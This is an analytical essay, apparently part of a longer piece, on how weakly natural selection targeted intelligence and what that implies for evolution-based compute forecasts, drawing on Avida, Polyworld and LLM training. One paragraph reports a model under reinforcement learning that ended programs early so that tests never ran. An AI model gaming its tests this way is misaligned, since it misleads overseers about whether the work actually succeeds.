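The share of the variation in fitness that a trait explains is the square of its correlation with fitness. A trait that explains 1% has a correlation of 0.1, so redirecting all selection to it would speed up its change tenfold, not a hundredfold. For a hundredfold speedup, the trait would have to explain only 0.01% of the variation to begin with.

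A new mutation with a tenth of the advantage likewise has about a tenth of the chance of spreading. But once the advantage is very small compared with the effects of drift, individual mutations spread almost at random. *Evolution is sampling error* gives the example of two variants that start out equally common, one of them 1% fitter. In a population of 300, the fitter variant takes over about 95% of the time, but in a very small population it does so barely more than half the time. Weak selection on cognition can still slightly bias which mutations spread in a small population, but the process is largely random.

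### A breeder with a tape measure

How much faster could hominin brains have grown if someone had bred for them? Suppose that a breeder keeps the larger-brained half of each generation. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average of the top half is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average. Taking the heritability of 0.66 from the Cayo Santiago macaques and the evolvability of 0.009 that Roseman and Auerbach used for human brains, the change per generation is

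0.8 × √0.66 × √0.009 ≈ 0.062

The breeder would increase average brain size by about 6% per generation and double it in about 12, if genetic variation did not run out. Hominin brains took about 74,000 generations to double, so the breeder would be roughly 6,000 times as fast.

The ratio is so large because net selection on hominin brains was so weak. The breeder's selection gradient is nearly 7, compared with about 0.001 for hominins. If fitness varied as much among hominins as among the breeder's animals, brain size accounted for only about a hundred-millionth of the variation in hominin fitness.

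But 12 generations is an optimistic estimate even for brain size. Selection uses up genetic variation, particularly when a breeder keeps few animals, and the doubled average would be more than eight standard deviations above the original. A more realistic rate comes from the guppies bred for larger brains, whose brains changed by about 1.5% per generation, a quarter of the rate in this calculation. At that rate, a doubling would take about 47 generations, and the breeder would be about 1,600 times as fast as hominin evolution.

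Much of the breeder's remaining advantage comes from removing the drawbacks of a large brain. The breeder supplies the extra food, which hominins had to find themselves, and could help with difficult births. In the earlier example, a 10% larger brain gave a 5% gain in offspring, but the drawbacks almost cancelled it. The benefits alone correspond to a gradient of 0.5, only 14 times weaker than the breeder's. If the true figures were anything like these, hominins were already under strong selection for what larger brains could do. Engineers can avoid some of the drawbacks, such as difficult births, but a larger artificial network still needs more computation to run.

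The ratio is even less reliable for cognition, because the breeder selects only for brain volume. Breeding directly for problem-solving would be slower if test scores were less heritable than brain size. With a heritability of 0.2 and the same evolvability, the change per generation would fall from 6% to about 3%.

Better wiring may also depend on mutations that have not yet occurred. With an effective population of 5,000, hominins had about 370 million births in 74,000 generations, while the breeder would have only 60,000 births in 12 generations. A mutation that arises once in every million births would have appeared about 370 times among the hominins, but would have a 6% chance of appearing at all among the breeder's animals. Strong selection can spread a rare mutation faster once it exists, but can't make the mutation appear sooner. The breeder could get more mutations by raising more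 animals in each generation, but for an engineer every extra candidate means more computation.

### Rewarding only the hardest task

On a computer, researchers can change what selection rewards and keep everything else the same. In Avida, a widely used system, short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Avida runs a program faster if it performs certain calculations, so that program reproduces sooner.

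*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested whether Avida programs could evolve a logic function called EQU. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical operation available to the programs was NAND, which outputs a 0 only when both inputs are 1. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, more than any other function in the experiment. Each run started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions, and lasted nearly 16,000 generations at that program's rate of reproduction.

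| What the experiment rewarded | Runs in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

Rewarding only EQU aimed selection at that function as precisely as possible, but none of the 50 populations evolved it. They failed even though they tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes, compared with 12.2 million in populations rewarded for all nine functions. Fifty failures make a success rate above about 6% unlikely, but they do not prove that success was impossible.

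The simpler functions helped because programs reused the instructions for them when building EQU. In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU after more than a hundred earlier steps in the lineage. When selection rewarded only EQU, it did nothing to preserve the parts until all of them were in place.

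The programs could evolve EQU through different sequences of steps. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations in which one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, and the lower overall success rate could have been due to chance. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, the final mutation produced EQU only because of the mutation immediately before it, which had reduced fitness. In the population the team examined in detail, that earlier mutation had roughly halved fitness by disabling NAND.

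A search that rejected every decline would have missed those routes, though it might have found others. An engineer who selects more strictly than nature therefore risks discarding useful intermediates, especially if only the best candidates survive each round.

The researchers rewarded only logic functions in this experiment, doubling the reward with each additional NAND operation that a function required. They did not test whether rewards for something unrelated, such as resistance to parasites, would have made EQU more likely to evolve. The results support breaking a cognitive goal into smaller ones, but give no reason to think that natural selection's other demands were equally useful.

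### When selection holds complexity down

Polyworld is closer to animal evolution. It is a simulated world in which agents with small neural networks see, move, eat, fight and mate. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, used it to test whether selection makes neural activity more complex or complexity merely drifts upward from a simple start. Their measure of complexity is high when parts of a network both specialise and work together.

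They first ran ten simulations with ordinary natural selection, each lasting about 400 generations. They then repeated each one with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but chose at random which individuals reproduced and which died. Any difference between the two versions was therefore due to selection. This is a more direct test of whether a trend is driven than biologists can run with fossils.

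At first, complexity grew faster with selection, because the original agents could not sustain their numbers and had to improve or die out. Once the agents could survive well enough, most changes to their networks made them worse, and selection kept complexity roughly constant. The randomly evolving agents then overtook them in complexity, and the final averages were about 0.33 without selection and 0.275 with it. In three of the ten runs with selection, complexity rose again near the end, apparently because the agents had found a better way to survive.

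For most of the simulation, natural selection held complexity below the level that chance alone produced. The simulated world was simple. Yaeger and colleagues expect that more varied environments would have favoured more complex networks, but they had not tested this.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers also selected directly for complexity. This raised complexity to about 0.9, roughly three times its level under natural selection, but produced no useful behaviour, as the agents consistently ended up spinning in circles. The researchers suspect that spinning increased the measure by changing what the agents saw. A breeder who selected for brain volume might likewise get large brains that were no better at thinking.

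### Why learning rarely evolved

*The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Avida programs had to follow winding trails of food. Each piece of food carried a number. One number always meant "go straight on", but the numbers for "turn left" and "turn right" changed for each new program. A program could not inherit the meanings of the turn numbers, so it did best if it learned them along the way.

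The researchers ran 50 populations in each of four environments. In three of the environments, the first part of the trail was predictable. For example, the first turn might always be to the right. In the fourth, the early turns were random.

| Start of the trail | Runs that evolved programs able to finish | Finished by learning | Finished by correcting each mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed turn | 18 of 50 | 3 | 15 |
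| Two fixed turns | 13 of 50 | 5 | 7 (plus one mixed strategy) |
| Early turns predictable from the food | 23 of 50 | 3 | 20 |
| Random turns | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The random trail rewarded learning from the first turn, but no program there got past that turn. The predictable trails let programs evolve simpler abilities first, such as moving forward, sensing food and returning to the trail after a wrong turn. In some lineages, programs then combined these abilities with memory and learned what the numbers meant. As in the experiment with EQU, the harder ability evolved only where simpler ones had already been rewarded.

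Even on the predictable trails, most successful programs never learned. At every turn they tried a default direction and, if it was wrong, stepped back and went the other way. Pontes and colleagues conclude that learning was rare because this strategy did almost as well, not because learning was difficult to compute. Learners still scored higher, typically reaching 97% to 99% of the maximum, compared with 78% to 84% for non-learners. The simpler strategy could therefore help a lineage evolve learning by providing some of the parts, but also hinder it by reducing the benefit of learning. To look for the mutations that make learning more likely, researchers can replay evolution from different points in a lineage's history, as Ferguson and Ofria (2023) did in Avida.

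Selection for a narrow task can produce a more general skill. In another experiment, aimed at more flexible learning, the meanings of the left and right numbers switched near the end of the trail. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn the meanings. In ten of those, the programs could keep relearning them however often they switched, even though their ancestors had only ever faced one switch.

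None of the 200 populations in the first experiment evolved relearning, which the team takes as evidence that relearning evolves only if it is useful during evolution. That seems likely, but the counts alone are weak evidence because only 50 of those populations evolved on the kind of trail used in the second experiment. If relearning evolved in 2% of populations whether or not it was useful, there would be a 36% chance of finding none among 50.

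### When the goal is misleading

Rewards for partial success help only if partial success leads towards the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that measuring progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it.

A common example is a maze in which simulated robots evolve to reach a target. If robots score higher the closer they finish to the target, and the highest scorers have the most offspring, the population tends to collect in a dead end right beside the target. The way out leads away from the target, so any robot that starts to take it gets a lower score. Computer scientists call a score like this deceptive.

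Lehman and Stanley's alternative, called novelty search, ignores the distance to the target. It rewards a robot for behaving differently from earlier ones, for example by reaching a part of the maze that none of them had reached. Once the nearby dead ends are no longer new, the search moves on. It solves the maze significantly more often than selection for closeness does.

A maze suits novelty search because its walls limit the places to explore. An open world allows far more ways to behave differently, and most of them are useless. For example, an agent that spins in circles at a slightly different speed would count as new. Novelty search therefore needs a good description of which differences matter, just as ordinary selection needs a good measure of success.

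*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because a score based on the final goal then gives less guidance about the next step. Stanley's slides illustrate this with a picture of a skull, which people had evolved on a computer by repeatedly choosing images they found interesting. When a program tried to evolve the same picture by selecting whatever looked most like it, typical results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. The images on the way to the skull did not look like skulls, so the program discarded them.

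The same may be true of the precursors of human intelligence. Every early fish would have scored zero on a test of abstract reasoning, however good its eyes were. Some of the selection that looks wasted may therefore have produced those precursors.

Selection that changes over time may also help a search avoid getting stuck. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes Avida populations in environments that changed in cycles. The cycles favoured organisms whose traits varied more in the short term, and over longer periods the populations explored more widely. A single fixed test does less to maintain that variation.

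### Can engineers grade the tests?

Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution can get stuck on designs that are better than any close alternative but far from the best. They reply that engineers could notice this and let the search explore more widely, or provide a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. The Avida experiments are good evidence that a graded series can work, even an imperfect one. EQU still evolved in a third of runs when one or two of the rewards for simpler functions were missing.

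When an engineer selects for more skills, progress on each one also slows less than proportionally. Suppose the engineer gives equal weight to 100 unrelated skills, so that each explains 1% of the differences in fitness. By the square-root rule, each skill still improves at a tenth of the maximum speed. If the skills share a genetic basis, as general intelligence would suggest, the slowdown is smaller because selection for one skill also improves the others. The engineer can therefore reward many skills that might be steps toward intelligence, without knowing in advance which will matter, and still make progress on each.

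The tests also have to measure the right thing at the right time. For example, selection made Midler and Vazquez's neural networks quicker to learn, but an engineer who tested them only before training would have missed this and might have discarded them.

It is much less certain that engineers could devise a suitable series of tests for general intelligence. Researchers can rank logic functions by difficulty by counting the NAND operations each one needs, but nobody has a comparable ordering of the abilities that lead from a worm's nervous system to human reasoning. Engineers can take hints from the order in which abilities evolved in animals, but some of those abilities may have mattered only because of our ancestors' bodies and habitats. If the tests leave out a necessary step, the search could fail as completely as the runs that rewarded only EQU, however strongly it selects for intelligence.

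## How far should evolutionary compute estimates come down?

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP includes no discount for the share of evolution's search that wasn't aimed at intelligence. In the passage Sempere quotes, Cotra expects human designs and training methods to be "about as efficient as natural selection". A forecaster who thinks evolution seldom selected for intelligence has to decide how much to reduce the estimate, and which part of the calculation to reduce.

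### What forecasters have subtracted

Shulman and Bostrom gave the widest range, suggesting that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute. This includes savings unrelated to aiming the search at intelligence, such as not testing the same lethal mutations repeatedly, so the part due to aim is smaller.

Reducing Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36, and reducing it by 10 leaves 10^31. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10^16, which a human brain performs in about ten seconds if it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. A reduction that large makes sense only if it is applied to the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range, where it would bring about 3 × 10^51 FLOP over a year down to 3 × 10^26.

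Cotra mentioned two possible savings but quantified neither. One was the cleaner test of behaviour described earlier. The other was that natural populations are probably far larger than they need to be, because their size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed. The response equation supports the second point, since it has no term for population size. With the same genetic variation and selection gradient, a billion animals evolve larger brains no faster than a million, but their brains do a thousand times as much computation. The larger population has an advantage mainly when progress depends on rare mutations.

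Cotra's model lowered the evolution figure over time, from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^36 by 2100. But this was a general allowance for better algorithms, so we can't infer from it what Cotra would have subtracted to account for how much of evolution's search was aimed at intelligence.

Ahuja and Schmidt list two other corrections. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, responded to the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms by cutting the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, which makes the forecast depend less on 10^41 but does not correct that number. Ege Erdil allowed for an estimate up to six orders of magnitude higher, in case Earth was unusually lucky.

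Ahuja and Schmidt also checked the total in a separate way. They started with the energy Earth receives from the Sun and assumed that life converts energy into computation as efficiently as a human body does. This gave an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's estimate. The agreement is some reassurance about the total, but the calculation doesn't show what selection favoured.

### Counting only our own line

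A useful mutation spreads only to descendants, so only one ancestral species at any moment was directly part of the search that led to human brains. Every member of that species counts, including those that died without offspring, because selection depends on some members breeding and others not.

Cotra's inputs combine the computation of a typical ancestor with a population of 10^21, far more animals than any single ancestral species is likely to have had.

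The table gives a rough count for our own lineage. The population sizes in the first three rows are guesses. For the worms, I use Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. For the rest, I use about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, the rate implied by 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain.

| Ancestors | Duration (years) | Alive at any time | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny worm-like animals | 100 million | 10^12 | 10^4 | 3 × 10^31 |
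| Fish and early land vertebrates | 300 million | 10^9 | 10^11 | 9 × 10^35 |
| Early mammals and primates | 200 million | 10^7 | 10^12 | 6 × 10^34 |
| Hominins | 2 million | 10^7 | 10^15 | 6 × 10^35 |

The total is about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude below 10^41. It could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. For instance, if the ancestral fish were a hundred times as numerous, the total would rise to about 10^38. The worms that make up all of Cotra's total add little to this one, because only a small share of the world's worms were our ancestors, and our later ancestors were not worms.

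But counting only our own line relies on hindsight. Someone who starts a simulated evolution doesn't know which population will succeed. If only one of a thousand similar lineages reached human intelligence, an engineer should expect to need the compute for roughly a thousand attempts.

Around half a dozen groups evolved large brains and flexible behaviour, and might count as attempts in this sense. If all of them could have gone further and only ours did, the last stage took about six attempts, which adds less than one order of magnitude. But if success also depended on a lucky brain plan early on, the number of attempts could be far higher. The ancestors of mussels, which lost their heads, are harder to count as an attempt because selection favoured other traits. An engineer aiming for intelligence could have changed the selection pressures on that population or stopped simulating it.

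The remaining lineages matter only as part of the environment, which, as noted earlier, an engineer can provide without evolving them.

### Two million years of hominins

Some forecasters may prefer to count only the period when brains grew most, roughly the past two million years. Two simple ways of doing this give very different answers.

The first takes a share of the total. Shulman and Bostrom's figures give hominins at most 10^18 of the world's 10^25 neurons, or one in ten million. Two million years is 6.3 × 10^13 seconds, about 0.6% of the 10^16 seconds in Cotra's estimate. This gives

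10^41 × 10^−7 × 0.0063 ≈ 6 × 10^31 FLOP

or a little under 10^32. The second method multiplies the number of people by the computation in each brain:

10^7 people × 10^15 FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10^13 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^35 FLOP

The second answer uses the same population and period as the first, and is 10,000 times larger only because it assigns more computation to each neuron. Dividing Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s among Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons gives 1 FLOP/s per neuron, while a brain with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 FLOP/s has 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron.

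Part of the mismatch comes from mixing two sources, since Cotra's worms perform roughly 33 FLOP/s per neuron. If we use those worms for the neuron count too, the first method gives about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 300. The rest arises because human neurons have far more synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, than worm neurons do, and estimates of the brain's computation usually depend on the number of synapses. Treating a human neuron like a worm's therefore gives too low a total, so 6 × 10^35 FLOP is the better figure.

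The estimate that assumes a population of 10^7 is probably still too high, because 10^7 is an upper limit for the population before agriculture, and early hominins had smaller brains and may have been much less numerous. With 5,000 people, the effective population size used in the drift calculation, the total would be 3 × 10^32. Real populations are usually larger than their effective size, so the true total probably lies between the two estimates.

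Whichever figure we choose leaves out the selection that produced the precursors hominins inherited. An engineer can't start from an early hominin, because nobody has a working simulation of one.

### Why the discounts don't simply multiply

Scaling down the smaller hominin count by the strength of selection on brain size would remove some computation twice, and would also remove some that an engineer would still need. Net selection on hominin brain size had a gradient of about 0.001, a thousandth of the benchmark of 1. Multiplying the count by a thousandth would give 6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is within reach of today's largest computers.

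The overlap is easiest to see with lineage and selection. Suppose one part in 100,000 of all neural computation took place on our line, and one part in 1,000 took place in animals under selection for better cognition. Multiplying the two leaves one part in 100 million. But if every animal on our line was under such selection, the correct fraction is still one in 100,000. The right formula is

fraction to keep = share on our line × share of that line under selection for cognition

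The second factor is probably much larger for our ancestors than for animals in general, because we chose this lineage for its intelligence. A forecaster who has already excluded springtails because they weren't our ancestors can't lower the estimate again because selection seldom favoured intelligence in springtails.

Time and strength overlap in the same way. The gradient of 0.001 includes the long pauses in brain growth, so a forecaster who leaves the pauses out of the count has to use the higher gradient of 0.003 for the rest.

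The discount for selection strength is also the hardest to convert into a reduction in computation. As in the breeder example, stronger selection doesn't make rare mutations appear sooner, so an engineer who needs them has to test just as many candidates.

A more careful version would be

compute needed = compute on our line × share that mattered ÷ gain from stronger selection ÷ chance that one run succeeds

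If a tenth of the 2 × 10^36 FLOP on our lineage mattered, and stronger selection would have achieved the same result with a tenth as many animals, the estimate falls to 2 × 10^34 FLOP. If only one run in a hundred succeeds, it rises back to 2 × 10^36. That leaves only the reduction from counting just our lineage, which a lower chance of success would also shrink.

Savings on testing are more independent of the others, because they reduce the computation per candidate, not the number of candidates. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an engineer could judge an organism's competence in far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, while a day of reasoning tests would take only about 10^20. But most of human intelligence depends on learning, so the engineer would still have to simulate a childhood before the tests could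 tell a good learner from a bad one.

### What AI training rewards

Developers of large language models found a different way to aim at cognition, through the two stages of training mentioned earlier.

In pretraining, the model reads text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, or penalty, for one prediction is

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

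The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, would affect the loss, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the average loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text.

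An animal's lifetime of decisions gets only one score, its number of surviving offspring, which also depends on storms, parasites and rivals. A model that trains on ten trillion tokens gets a score for each one, based only on how well it predicted that token. Individual scores are noisy, since even an excellent model can't predict which name a novelist will choose. But training averages over many tokens at a time, so a small improvement is much less likely to be lost than a useful mutation in a single animal.

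The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program makes successful behaviour more likely. A computer can check the results of some tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. If a model makes 16 attempts at one problem and four succeed, training raises the probability of the steps in those four attempts and lowers the probability of the steps in the other twelve.

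Here a single score may cover thousands of tokens, which makes the feedback sparser than in pretraining and a little more like fitness. But the score still depends on solving the problem, whereas fitness also depends on finding food, resisting infection and attracting a mate. The score is therefore close to the clean test Cotra had in mind.

### Where training misses its target

Neither stage rewards intelligence itself. A model can lower its loss by reciting a famous speech from memory as well as by working out how an argument ends. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. In their experiments, models memorised their training data until this capacity was full, and only then began to rely more on patterns that also worked on new text. Developers train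 large models on far more text than they could store, so memorising can lower the loss only so far, but it still takes up some of the training.

Difficult reasoning may also account for little of the loss. Suppose one token in a hundred requires it, and the probability a model gives the correct token rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on those tokens alone. The model has become much better at reasoning, but its average loss falls by only about 0.006 nats.

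Kaplan's figures show that a model with lower pretraining loss can still be less capable overall. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, with a pretraining loss of about 0.876 against 0.902. But o3 had far more reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, and it scored 149 on an index of overall capability, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

Reinforcement learning has a weakness too, because a model can satisfy the grader without doing the task. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on programming problems had learned to end the program early, so some of the tests never ran. The simulated agents that spun in circles to raise their complexity score had found a similar shortcut.

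The skills may also be narrower than the scores suggest. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given very many attempts. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made those models' existing abilities more reliable. But the models were fairly small, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

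Even so, training selects for cognition much more directly than natural selection did. A model is rewarded for what it computes, even when it memorises a speech or tricks a grader, whereas most of an animal's fitness depended on things other than cognition.

### The training runs of 2026

The largest training runs still use a tiny fraction of evolution's total compute. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about fifty million times the compute used to train the first GPT model in 2018.

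*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the company's models from this year, so the largest may have used more.

| What is counted | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|
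| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 100 trillion |
| Our own line of descent | 2 × 10^36 | 2 billion |
| Hominins, by people and brain computation | 6 × 10^35 | 600 million |
| Hominins, by share of neurons and time | 6 × 10^31 | 60,000 |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 1 |

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10^27 FLOP is what about a thousand people's brains perform in 30 years.

The compute figure for a final training run leaves out the experiments that led up to it, which Epoch AI counts as part of a developer's research spending. Evolution's total includes all its failures, so a fair comparison should include those experiments too. Even if they took a hundred times as much computation as the final run, the total would be only about 10^29 FLOP.

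Nobody could rerun evolution in full on today's computers either. One of the largest AI data centres, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Running continuously, the site could do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. It would need more than four trillion years to reach 10^41 FLOP, and tens of millions of years to cover only our own line of descent.

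Epoch AI estimates that the computation in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. If the evolutionary estimate were lowered from 10^41 to 10^36, a training run could therefore match it about seven years sooner, in roughly 2039 instead of 2046. Power supplies and budgets may not allow such growth for that long.

### How much of the gap is due to aim?

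GPT-6 Astra and similar models reached their skills in mathematics and programming with about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution used. They do not match people at everything, but 10^41 FLOP was an extremely loose upper bound for those skills. We cannot conclude from this that better aim reduced the computation needed by 14 orders of magnitude.

Human text gives language models some of the results of earlier selection, and it also supplies their training target. The next token is worth predicting only because a person with a human brain wrote it, so we can't neatly separate the benefit of good data from the benefit of a target well aimed at intelligence.

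Gradients, which measure how each parameter affects the loss, give engineers another large advantage. Testing each parameter separately in a network with a billion parameters would take about a billion runs of the network. The standard method calculates all of those effects with roughly the computation of three runs. Natural selection tests many genetic variants at once, because each animal carries many of them, so its disadvantage is smaller than this comparison suggests. But it can't work out which changes would help before trying them.

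The French AI safety centre CeSIA explains that Cotra's genome anchor assumes a training process much like evolution, except that gradients search the possible designs far more efficiently. The anchor's median is 10^33 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, and the difference doesn't come from aiming at a different ability. These are assumptions rather than measurements, and the anchors also differ in how they count parameters. But they show that a change of method alone could plausibly account for more than half of the gap.

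Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the training computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, which compounds to a factor of nearly 50,000 over six years. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. Developers were already training models to predict the next token in 2020, and they still do. Much of the saving since then must therefore have come from hitting the same target more efficiently, although the growth of reinforcement learning also changed the target.

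Algorithms are also where Cotra's forecast went wrong, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra's central forecast put AGI in the 2050s, which Alexander now considers too late. The forecast implied that effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because compute itself grew 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

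Alexander also found that dropping the extreme anchors barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10^41.) Lowering the evolution anchor to count only the search aimed at intelligence would therefore have done little to correct Cotra's dates. That adjustment matters mainly to people who use the evolution anchor on its own, as an upper bound.

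In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander highlights a reply to the retrospective by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. The evolution anchor has a similar weakness, because its starting figure of 10^41 would be the same whether researchers were training networks on text, on video games or by random mutation.

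Another disagreement is about whether AI has had a paradigm shift since Cotra's report. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make the calculations irrelevant, and Alexander thinks none has arrived. Alexander does see a jump around 2024 in the length of tasks that AI could complete, and he attributes it to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Someone who gives Yudkowsky more credit could call test-time compute the new paradigm. Either way, part of the jump came from changing the aim of training, as developers had begun to reward models for reaching correct answers as well as for predicting text.

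Kaplan's figures come closest to isolating the effect of that change. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had pretraining losses of 0.902 to 0.904, so they predicted text almost equally well, but their capability scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Most of these gains probably came from reinforcement learning, which aims more directly at solving problems. But that stage also added computation and new training problems, and taught the OpenAI models to reason at length before answering. It started with networks that had already learned much from human text. An engineer who had only a well-aimed test and random networks to improve by mutation would be in a position much closer to that of the Avida researchers who rewarded EQU alone and never saw it evolve.
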